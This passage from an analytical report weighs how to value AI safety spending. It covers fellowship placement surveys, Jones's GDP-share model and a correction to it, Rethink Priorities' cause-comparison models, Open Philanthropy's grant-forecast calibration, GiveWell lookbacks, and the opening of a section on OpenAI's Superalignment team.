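The Atlas Fellowship, last in CAIS's ranking, closed within months. In the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), its co-founder gave three reasons: the funding landscape had changed, the program had succeeded "to a lesser degree" than hoped, and the co-founder and other staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves. This fits the forecast but is a weak test of it, because Atlas had broader aims than AI safety and the statement doesn't report how many of its fellows became researchers. The model also left out the good that staff could do by moving to AI safety work.

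By the time the models came out, CAIS had replaced MLSS with another course that it expected to be more cost-effective. CAIS had proposed testing the three highest scores, those of the social, the workshop and the contest, by comparing participants' research before and after each program with that of a control group. It doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

Recent evidence on student groups is limited. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues report that their group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in one academic year. They call that year an outlier, so it can't be treated as typical of student groups.

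AI Safety Camp has reached its eleventh edition and says its alumni have founded ten organizations. One alumnus, Ariel Gil, wrote in 2025 that without the camp it would probably have taken at least another year to get a full-time job in the field. By this account, the camp sped up Gil's entry into the field, which is worth much less than adding a new researcher. By the same reasoning as for the rival wheat breeder, a one-year head start is worth about 20% of a long career at a 20% discount rate, and a six-month head start is worth about 11%.

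### Where alumni work now

MATS, a training program that pairs about 120 fellows per cohort with experienced researchers, considers speeding people up to be its main purpose. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports a survey in which 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the share of all alumni doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what the others were doing. Of the respondents, 10% said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

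MATS ran a larger survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. In every cohort it reported separately, at least 83% worked at an AI safety organization. In the same table, the share working at a frontier lab ranged from 50 to 100% across cohorts, so the categories must overlap heavily. The accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organizations, 50 to 80% or more. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply. When asked what MATS had done for them, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills can add to the total amount of good research, but a stronger resume may just help one candidate get a job ahead of another.

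Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used LinkedIn profiles rather than survey replies to track 647 alumni of nine fellowships. About 80% still worked in AI safety, though Clay judged this quickly and without a formal definition, and could include only people who had listed their fellowship. Around 4.5% worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Anyone who thinks such jobs increase the danger should assign those alumni a negative value, but CAIS's default inputs gave even the least relevant research a value of zero or more. More than a fifth of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship, so if each program takes full credit for them, the combined total will exceed the actual number of researchers.

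### Would they have become researchers anyway?

High placement rates don't show how many participants would have entered the field without the program. Thomas-Walters audited 17 training programs and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. In the earlier MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined without any stipend. People that motivated may well have entered the field without help.

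Hiring a graduate also adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, in a field whose main shortages are of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers. If that is right, many graduates are competing for the same junior jobs, and the models' main assumption, that every extra researcher means extra research, is weaker than it was in 2023. Nobody seems to have tested this assumption by asking employers whom they would have hired instead.

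The first question is cheaper to study. Most programs score their applicants and reject a large majority, so they could compare people who barely got in with people who narrowly missed. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026 and scored many of them on a common scale. Thomas-Walters suggests checking who works full-time in AI safety eighteen months later, and pooling data from several programs because each is small.

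Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that jobs and papers may be misleading measures when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results; the largest funder may therefore know more than outsiders do. Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs training courses, objected that the top three participants in a group of fifteen may have more impact than the other twelve combined, and that a comparison at the cutoff does not cover them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the program. ML4Good has since published its own assessment, including a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

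## Putting a value on alignment and AI governance research

A quality-adjusted research year measures effort, but donors also want to know how that effort affects the risk. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates, even very rough ones, of how much $10 million to a particular group would lower the risk of extinction from AI. A few published models are meant to produce estimates of this kind. They combine the size of the risk, the effect of spending on it, and the value of the lives at stake.

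### What share of GDP to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimated what share of GDP the United States should spend to make a catastrophe less likely, counting only people who are alive now. The simplest version of the calculation is

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \cdot \delta \cdot v$$

Here $s$ is the share of GDP to spend and $\delta$ is the risk that AI kills everyone, which Jones sets at 1% over the next decade or two. The value of a person's remaining life, $v$, is 180 years of average consumption, because US agencies value a life at about $10 million and average consumption is $56,000 a year. The last input, $\eta$, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones sets it at 0.01. Multiplying the three inputs gives 1.8% of GDP.

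The value of a life is a standard figure. The risk estimate is a guess, but a cautious one, since a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers found median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones offers no evidence for the effect of spending, saying only that 0.01 seems plausible as a minimum.

In the full model, some of the risk is beyond the reach of any spending, and each additional year's worth of GDP removes the same fraction of what is left of the rest:

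$$\delta(z) = \delta_0\left[\,1-\varphi+\varphi\,(1-\xi)^{z}\,\right]$$

Here $z$ is total spending in years of GDP, and $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending. $\varphi$ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and $\xi$ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets $\varphi$ and $\xi$ to one half and assumes ten years in which to spend. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year.

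That answer can't be right as it stands. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With GDP of about $85,000 per person, it costs each American around $134,000. At $10 million per life, the reduction in risk is worth only $33,000. Jones's equation appears to count ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. The table shows some of Jones's results, and what the same model gives when all the years of cost are included. (The last row isn't one of Jones's cases. It uses the lower median from the survey.)

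| Assumptions | Share of GDP per year, Jones's equation | With the full cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0 |
| Five years left instead of ten | 16.9% | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | about 5% |
| Risk of 5% | about 33% | about 8% |

So the case for very large spending holds if the risk is 5%, or if future people count, but not at the baseline. These figures come from the March 2025 draft. In the summary of the chapter published later, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

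Even without this correction, the best level of spending depends heavily on how much risk the spending removes. In Jones's version, it drops from 7.2% of GDP to zero if spending a year's GDP removes 15% of the removable risk instead of 20%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. Jones drew $\xi$ evenly from 0 to 0.99, so in about 90% of all the runs, a year's GDP would remove at least a tenth of the removable risk. Someone who doesn't know whether the right figure is a half or a thousandth would give low values much more weight.

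### The first billion dollars

Funders need to know how much the next billion dollars will lower the risk, and Jones's two formulas give very different answers. In the full model, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.0012 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). In the simple version, if the country already spends $1 billion a year, another billion lowers it by about 0.1 basis points, or 80 times as much.

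The break-even point lies between the two formulas' estimates. With about 340 million Americans, a reduction of 0.003 basis points saves 100 lives on average, which is worth $1 billion at $10 million per life. A dollar therefore returns about 40 cents under the first formula and about $34 under the second. Early money probably does achieve more per dollar, because funders can pick the best projects first, but nobody has measured how much more.

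Charitable funders tend to use even higher figures, often between 0.2 and 7 basis points per billion dollars. At one basis point per billion, funding would save 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, at $1,250 each. That would be very cheap, but the number of lives saved is only as reliable as the basis-point estimate used to calculate it.

### A model for choosing between causes

In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities released a model for comparing work on extinction risk with global health and animal welfare. For extinction risk, the calculation is in outline

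$$\text{value per dollar} = \frac{p\,\left[\,g\,\Delta_{+}-(1-g)\,\Delta_{-}\right]Y}{C}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a project has any effect, $g$ the chance that the effect is good, $\Delta_{+}$ the fall in risk if it is good, $\Delta_{-}$ the rise if it is bad, $Y$ the years of human life at stake, and $C$ the cost. Users can set every input. The placeholder values for a very large AI safety project gave it a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it had an effect, there was a 30% chance that it would do harm, and the harm would be 30% as large as the potential benefit. With these values, the expected reduction in risk is 1.6% of the reduction the project would achieve if it succeeded.

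Unlike Jones's model, this one allows for failure and harm, but the result still depends mostly on the years of life at stake. By default, the model covers only the next thousand years and assumes people stay on Earth. Users can also let humanity settle other star systems at a constant speed. The settled volume then grows with the cube of time, and the total years of life grow with the fourth power of the time until extinction. Doubling the speed multiplies the value of preventing extinction by 8, and doubling the time multiplies it by 16. Rethink Priorities found that these two inputs mattered more than any others, and described both as radically uncertain. One reader complained that the model undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup>. Another replied that futures that large are possible only if the risk of extinction later falls to almost zero.

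With a long future, the model's average result kept switching between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 simulations to the next. A project that lowers the risk by 0.1 basis points makes the difference between survival and extinction in only one or two of those simulations, and a single simulation in which it backfires can reverse the result. Rethink Priorities needed billions of simulations to get a stable average, and called the model inadequate for definitive comparisons. More simulations remove this noise but can't improve the guesses used as inputs. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* concluded that nobody can have much confidence in a single estimate of what reducing the risk is worth if they don't have much confidence in any one scenario.

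Rethink Priorities' newer model guides real donations through a fund that the organization launched in 2026. For each charitable fund it supports, the model estimates the effects in six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead, then weights each period and adds up the results. According to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, some work on extinction risk scores in the trillions for distant periods, whereas health programs score in the thousands for the near term. Almost any weight on the distant future would therefore put extinction risk first. To avoid this, the model combines 14 sets of moral and empirical views. Five of them, with a combined weight of 30%, give no weight to effects more than 100 years away.

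Attitudes to risk can reverse the result too. One option gives less and less weight to outcomes above the 97.5th percentile, and none above the 99.9th. Applied to the placeholder project of 2023, it would remove about 97% of the benefit, because all the good outcomes are in the top 2%. The harm would keep its full weight, so the project's score would become negative even though the evidence about it hadn't changed. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the 97.5% threshold is a judgment call and that a different one would have produced different results. It also says that its assumption about how much specific projects can reduce extinction risk is uncertain.

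### From a finding to a law

Governance research has a longer route to lower risk. Someone has to turn a finding into a proposal, lawmakers have to pass it, companies have to comply, and compliance has to make AI safer. The expected reduction in risk is

$$\Delta = p_{\text{proposal}} \cdot p_{\text{law}} \cdot p_{\text{compliance}} \cdot R \cdot s$$

where $R$ is the reduction if everything works, $s$ is the share due to the research, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a $2 million study has a 30% chance of shaping a bill, the bill has a 20% chance of passing, and companies have a 70% chance of complying. If the law would lower the risk by 5 basis points and the study deserves a tenth of the credit, the expected reduction is 0.021 basis points, or about 10 per billion dollars.

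That looks excellent next to the other estimates, but all five inputs are invented. If each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically off by a factor of almost five. When the people who want the grant supply the inputs, it is quite possible that all five are too high by a factor of two, which would make the result 32 times too high.

Published estimates for such work are scarce and no firmer. One model of efforts to improve powerful institutions, including the US president's office, left a reader unsure whether it implied 100 basis points per billion dollars or only 1, because the period of spending wasn't clear. One of the people behind it answered that 100 was the right reading, but that they had paid less attention to getting the absolute numbers right. At 100 basis points per billion, $1 billion would remove a whole percentage point of risk, as much as the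 entire risk from AI in Jones's baseline. (The estimate covered other existential risks as well.)

Even after a law has passed, it is hard to say who deserves the credit. One example is the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which deals with threats that could kill people on a global scale, including those from new technologies. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, helped create the advocacy group Global Shield and gave it $550,000 when it was short of money. In September 2024 Global Shield held a summit where members of Congress and officials discussed how to carry out the law. RAND then published an assessment of catastrophic risks, which the Department of Homeland Security used for its own assessment.

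The grant may deserve less credit than the order of events suggests, because Congress had passed the law almost two years before the summit, and the law itself required the government to assess these risks. The sponsors in Congress, the groups that lobbied for the law, RAND, and the officials who carried it out can all claim a share of the credit. The summit may still have helped. If it led agencies to act six months sooner, it would be credited with just under 4% of the benefit under the wheat breeders' formula, at an 8% discount rate. The size of that benefit is still unknown, because an assessment doesn't lower any risk until someone acts on it.

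Even honest claims of credit needn't add up to 100%. Suppose two groups each win over a lawmaker, and a bill passes with exactly the votes it needs. Losing either vote would have defeated the bill, so each group can truthfully claim full credit for the law, and their claims add up to 200%. If the bill had one more vote than it needed, it would have survived losing one of those votes but not both, so neither group changed the outcome by itself. A funder deciding on one grant should ask what would change without it, but adding up the answers for every grant doesn't give the return on the whole field.

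Rethink Priorities describes two further complications. A grant may only replace money that another funder would have given. Policy groups also often try to persuade the same lawmakers, so a clumsy campaign by one can ruin the others' chances. The second problem is more serious for AI than for global health, where charities mostly work in different countries and use different methods. The value of one policy grant therefore depends on what other grantees do, which estimating each grant separately leaves out.

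### How the pace of AI changes the payoff

All these estimates depend on how much time is left. Research has to be ready before people build the systems it is meant to make safe, and AI may soon be able to do the same research itself. Suppose a project takes $a$ years to finish and AI could do the same work after $b$ years. If the decisive moment has a chance $h$ of arriving in any given year, the chance that it arrives while the project's results exist only because of the project is

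$$P = (1-h)^{a}-(1-h)^{b}$$

This has the same structure as the breeder's head start, with AI as the rival. Some illustrative numbers show what faster progress does:

| Pace of AI | Yearly chance of the decisive moment | AI could do the work after | Two-year project matters | Five-year project matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 8 years | 38% | 16% |
| Medium | 20% | 5 years | 31% | 0% |
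| Fast | 30% | 3 years | 15% | 0% |

The two-year project loses more than half its value between the slow and the fast case, and the five-year project loses all of it. Many governance projects look like five-year projects, since a legislature has to act on a study before the study affects anyone. The main exception is research on whether people can trust the work that AI does. People need the results before they hand the rest of the research over to AI, so they can't wait for AI to produce them.

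Forecasts of the pace of AI progress have been poor lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months or so. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts also expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

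Some forecasts were accurate, and some were too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The big miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as it predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

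Many of the forecasting misses Todd describes also share a cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. It did, so forecasts that assumed a rate between the old and new trends were all too slow. These misses are closer to one mistake than to dozens of independent ones, so a funder shouldn't assume that the next forecasts will also be too slow. But a funder who plans around a single date will probably be wrong by years, and can guard against this by checking whether a project would still be worth funding if AI progressed twice as fast.

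In Jones's model, the time left affects how much risk money can remove. With five years instead of ten, yearly spending rises slightly, but the spending removes only 44% of the removable risk instead of 67%. Rethink Priorities' 2026 model instead discounts the value of causes other than AI safety by 40%, because AI might make work on them irrelevant. Rethink Priorities told a reader that one of its researchers chose this figure by informally asking several people, some of them at AI labs, and then using personal judgment. It also said that raising the discount to 90% would not move much more money to AI safety, because diminishing returns and attitudes to risk also affect the split.

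### Research that makes things worse

Jones assumes that more spending can only reduce risk, so the formula can't produce a negative return. But some safety research also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, describes a tension in the field between helping leading companies build highly capable AI and making that AI safe.

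Suppose all safety work together lowers the risk by 1 basis point for every month that passes before the decisive moment. A project that lowers the risk by half a basis point but brings that moment forward by one month then makes the world less safe, even if its results are sound and developers use them. An estimate that counts only the project's results would show a clear success. Faster progress may also have benefits, such as earlier cures for disease, but leaving the effect on speed out of the estimate amounts to assuming it is zero.

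Rethink Priorities' 2023 model includes possible harm, but its placeholder values set the harm at only 30% of the benefit. With those values, the project is worthwhile on average unless it backfires in more than 77% of the cases where it has any effect. If the harm were as large as the benefit, that threshold would fall to 50%. The model also treats its inputs as independent. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity could spread quickly through space, their expected value might be massively negative.

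### Are explicit estimates worth making?

The best argument for writing these estimates down is that other people can check them. Jones published the equation and every input, so a reader can find the missing years of cost. A grantmaker's unexplained sense that a project is promising may contain an equally large error that nobody will find. Rethink Priorities makes a similar case for its model, and says there is little reason to think the calculations in people's heads are any better.

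The stakes are also so large that even a small effect can justify the spending. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without special concern for the distant future. The break-even point of 0.003 basis points per billion dollars supports their argument, since good research could plausibly achieve that. Even when divided by ten to include all the years of cost, the simple version of Jones's formula implies spending 0.18% of GDP, or about $52 billion a year. That is about fifty times what Coefficient Giving was on track to commit in 2026.

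But a low threshold helps only if the research does more good than harm, and none of these models contains evidence that it does. Their most important input, the effect of spending on risk, has no track record. The forecast for beef cattle genetics was more than double the later estimate, even though it could draw on decades of data about productivity and adoption. Estimates for safety research are therefore much better at showing what a funder would have to believe to justify a grant than at predicting what the grant will return. They are particularly weak for choosing between two safety projects, because the stakes are the same for both and only the unmeasured effect on risk differs.

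Better forecasting may eventually help. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that it is still unclear how well they handle conditional ones, which are about how one event would change the chance of another. Funders need conditional forecasts because they want to know how much a grant would reduce the risk. These forecasts are also harder to score than ordinary ones, since nobody sees what would have happened if the funder had decided differently.

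## Scored grant forecasts at Open Philanthropy

It is possible to check forecasts of what a grantee will do with the money, but not yet forecasts of how much the grant will lower the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) first recorded grant forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. At first, staff made little effort to ensure that the results could be measured, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed how the forecasts had turned out. The review covers everything the organization funded, including farm animal welfare and global health, and gives no separate score for AI safety.

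### How staff make and score forecasts

A staff member who recommends a grant writes up the case for it and can add forecasts, each with a probability and a deadline. Prieto's slides *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), from a workshop at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, illustrate the format with invented forecasts about the institute, such as an 80% chance that it would hire at least two postdocs by July 2022. One real forecast gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in two European countries besides the UK by 2018. The same staff member usually marks the forecast true or false when the grant comes up for renewal or the deadline passes.

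By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and the staff had marked 743 as true or false:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

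Calibration was good except at the top, where only five of eight near-certain events happened. If each had really had a 95% chance, three or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Eight forecasts are too few to show how large the error is, but the first row adds more, because giving an event a 6% chance is the same as being 94% sure it won't happen. In the two rows together, the staff were nearly certain 52 times and wrong eight times, which is 15% when they expected about 6%. They were still overconfident, but much less so than in the last row alone.

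A reader pointed out that several other rows err in the same direction. Open Philanthropy responded by fitting a line to the calibration curve, which gave a slope between 0.77 and 1.00. A slope of 1 is perfect calibration, and a lower slope means overconfidence. If the slope is in the middle of that range and forecasts of 50% are accurate, events forecast at 90% happen about 85% of the time.

The forecasts show little sign of general optimism. Only 2% of them were about bad events, and 51% of all the forecasts came true. Even if every forecast had been at the top of its row, the average would have been just under 55%. So on average the staff were at most about three percentage points too optimistic, a much smaller bias than that of weapons contractors.

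GiveWell, which directs donations to health and development programs in poor countries, has a similar record. It made 660 grant forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 that had resolved. Events forecast as likely happened slightly less often than predicted, and those forecast as unlikely happened slightly more often. GiveWell and its grantees were also often too optimistic about timelines.

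### The Brier score

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of all events happen, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely. The Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

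Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, which Prieto splits into three parts:

$$0.217 = 0.004 - 0.037 + 0.250$$

The 0.004 is the penalty for imperfect calibration. The 0.037 is resolution, the credit for separating events that happened from events that didn't, and the 0.250 is the score for always forecasting the average frequency. Resolution could have reached 0.25, so the staff got only about 15% of the possible credit. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only forecast 32% or 68% would have scored about the same overall.

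Based on the counts in the table, if we pair each event that happened with each one that didn't, the event that happened had the higher forecast in about 71% of pairs. That is better than the 54% for NIH reviewers' scores and citations among strong proposals, though whether someone will hire a postdoc is presumably easier to predict than citations.

One possible explanation, which Prieto attributes to Muehlhauser, is that good resolution takes research, and the staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150. The comparison is rough because both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's staff and could update their forecasts. Open Philanthropy's forecasts didn't seem to get more accurate over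 time.

### Longer horizons and missing scores

Long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones. But the staff chose their own questions and may have avoided difficult long-range ones, so this doesn't show that the distant future is as easy to predict as the near future. Such selection can make a large difference. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened in the Good Judgment Project, where the organizers picked the questions, but long-range forecasts scored better than short-range ones on PredictionBook, where users pick their own. Open Philanthropy's horizons were also fairly short. About half the forecasts had horizons of two years or less, only 13% had horizons of four years or more, and no forecast scored by 2022 could have had one much longer than six years.

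Prieto acknowledges two other weaknesses. Forecasters usually scored themselves, so they could pick easy questions or read an ambiguous result in their own favor, perhaps without noticing. Outsiders could do the scoring instead, but much of the information is confidential, and they might annoy grantees by asking for it. The scored forecasts also weren't a random sample. Of the forecasts that had come due, 45% had no verdict, mostly because staff were waiting for a grant to come up for renewal, but sometimes because the forecast was too vague or would have taken too long to check.

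Coefficient Giving closed its fund for outside forecasting work in March 2026, though its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants. It doesn't seem to have published a newer review, even though most of the 1,448 forecasts not yet due in 2022 must have come due by now. The old record may be a poor guide to current grants because Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks also date from 2026.

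### Milestones and payoff

A forecast that a grantee will hire two people can be right even if the grant achieves nothing. Suppose a funder pays ten alignment teams to hire researchers, gives each team an 80% chance of succeeding, and eight succeed. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated whether those teams make AI safer, make no difference, or speed up dangerous systems. The payoff also depends on whether the research works, whether developers use it, and what would have happened without the grant. If the funder is right about hiring but overestimates the combined effect of these other factors tenfold, it will overestimate the payoff tenfold. The Beef CRC delivered 18 of its 19 planned products but returned less than half of what its planners had forecast.

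Open Philanthropy's record tests how well its staff know their grantees. This is useful because a team that makes no hires won't produce much research. But the Brier score counts every forecast equally, and as Prieto notes, the probability of an event is unrelated to its importance. If a staff member forecasts five hires and one crucial result at 80% each, and only the hires happen, their score is 0.14, much better than the organization's average.

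Some of the forecasts come closer to predicting payoff. One was that a grantee would play a lead role in winning more than 20 corporate pledges to stop caging hens, which would benefit over 20 million birds if the companies kept their pledges. Another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call a grantee's work "very good" after two years. An expert's opinion may be the best available measure of alignment research, but forecasting it tests whether staff can predict that opinion, and the expert may be wrong about the research.

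Better forecasts are also hard to write. Muehlhauser (2019) writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts are imprecise because the factors that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible to state precisely, or would take far too much work to. A forecast about hiring is easy to score partly because it leaves those factors out.

### Forecasts of ten years or more

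Since payoff can take decades, Muehlhauser also looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He mainly found that past forecasts are hard to learn from. Many are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 prediction of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, and researchers who tried to score this had to guess because their sources had no figures for exactly that year.

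Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and the studies usually had no baseline to show how difficult the questions were. Muehlhauser found many of these problems in existing studies, including those by Albright and by Kott and Perconti. He then commissioned a new study, which had some of the same problems.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions about politics and economics, some looking 25 years ahead. But when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Accuracy had declined toward chance over three to five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed. Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023. Even those results may not apply to grants, because Tetlock chose his questions more carefully than grantmakers, who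 write theirs in a hurry.

### Looking back at AI safety grants

Instead of scoring forecasts, one can ask what became of the grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this for 23 grants worth $803,650 from a fund that supports AI safety and other work on the long-term future. Six did better than expected, five about as well as expected and three less well than hoped. Three failed, and for the other six, with 36% of the money, Sempere found too little information to judge. So somewhere between 48% and 74% of the grants met expectations, depending on what happened to those six. (Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40%, but the table gives 48% by number and 41% by money.)

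Sempere based the verdicts on brief web searches and used his own judgment of what was "expected", since the fund's reasons for its grants were sometimes opaque. He also left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Grants counted as successes had often only reached an intermediate milestone. For example, Robert Miles got $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant better than expected, but said its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some broader change, which is hard to measure.

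Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes the same difficulty in a program that has given out about $3 million, some of it for AI safety. One grant paid for a survey on trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The researchers published their paper, but the blog's author still couldn't tell whether it would change anyone's mind. The author had suspected that some projects were likely to reach "a cool intermediate accomplishment" and then stagnate, and reports being right in almost every case. This relies on memory rather than scored forecasts, but it suggests that funders can sometimes tell in advance when a milestone won't lead to further progress.

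A missed milestone doesn't prove that a grant failed. The same program paid a team to write software for checking the designs of drug trials. After GPT-4 came out, the team switched to AI safety research, which the author generally approves of. A forecast that the software would be used in drug approvals would have proved false.

Funders' reviews of their own grants tend to start with the successes. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson picks out three "awesome" grants from Manifund's program and calls the assessments "low-confidence hot takes." For one of these grants, four grantmakers gave $143,200 to the founders of Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside AI models during training. Richardson thinks the group would probably have found other funding, so Manifund's money mainly let it start several months earlier.

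### What a fuller check looks like

GiveWell now repeats its original calculation a few years after some of its grants, with what it has learned since. It published the first of these "lookbacks" in 2025. Six of them show how far estimates can miss even for programs that mostly deliver well-studied treatments:

| Grant | Later estimate compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Cash for vaccinating children, Nigeria | 7,900 deaths averted instead of 4,300 |
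| Vitamin A supplements, Nigeria | 450 deaths averted instead of 2,200 |
| Chlorine dispensers for drinking water, Africa | About a third as many users |
| Fortified flour, India | Far more cost-effective |
| Malaria nets, Democratic Republic of the Congo | About as cost-effective |
| Pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | About as cost-effective |

These six show a wide spread, but they can't show whether GiveWell is too optimistic in general, because it picks grants to review that are large or relevant to coming decisions. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* explains the two biggest changes in deaths averted. Vaccinating a child cost about $20 instead of $40. In the vitamin A program, fewer children were deficient than expected, and more would have received supplements anyway. Forecasts about the grantee's milestones would have missed the second problem.

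The dispensers are an even clearer case. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reports that the grantee installed about as many as planned, so a forecast of installations would have come true. But far fewer people used them than the grantee's monitoring had indicated. GiveWell discovered this only because a separate study in Kenya found much lower use. Independent surveys followed, and GiveWell did not renew the funding. Open Philanthropy's staff typically learn from the grantee whether a forecast came true, so they could miss a problem like this.

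Lookbacks can also be wrong. Less than two weeks after publishing the first two, GiveWell found an error in the vaccination figures. Correcting it raised the estimate of deaths averted by all of its grants to that program from about 27,000 to about 45,000.

GiveWell also tries to check what would have happened without its money. In Tanzania it paid advisers who helped the government supply clinics with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia, and the share of clinics that stocked it rose from about 50% to 90%. But the government already wanted to increase the supply, so GiveWell looked at medicines the advisers were not working on. Their availability had also risen, but more slowly. The difference is only modest evidence that the advisers helped. Alignment funders could make a similar comparison between how widely AI developers use methods the funders paid for and how widely they use similar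 methods the funders didn't pay for, though there would be far fewer cases to compare.

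## Two alignment research programs measured against their stated goals

GiveWell can redo its calculations because it wrote them down before it spent the money. Large alignment research programs seldom begin with such a calculation, but two had public goals that can now be compared with later events. One is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which set out to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. The other is mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how a neural network works by studying its internal parts.

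### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. The team's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans, which OpenAI believed could arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

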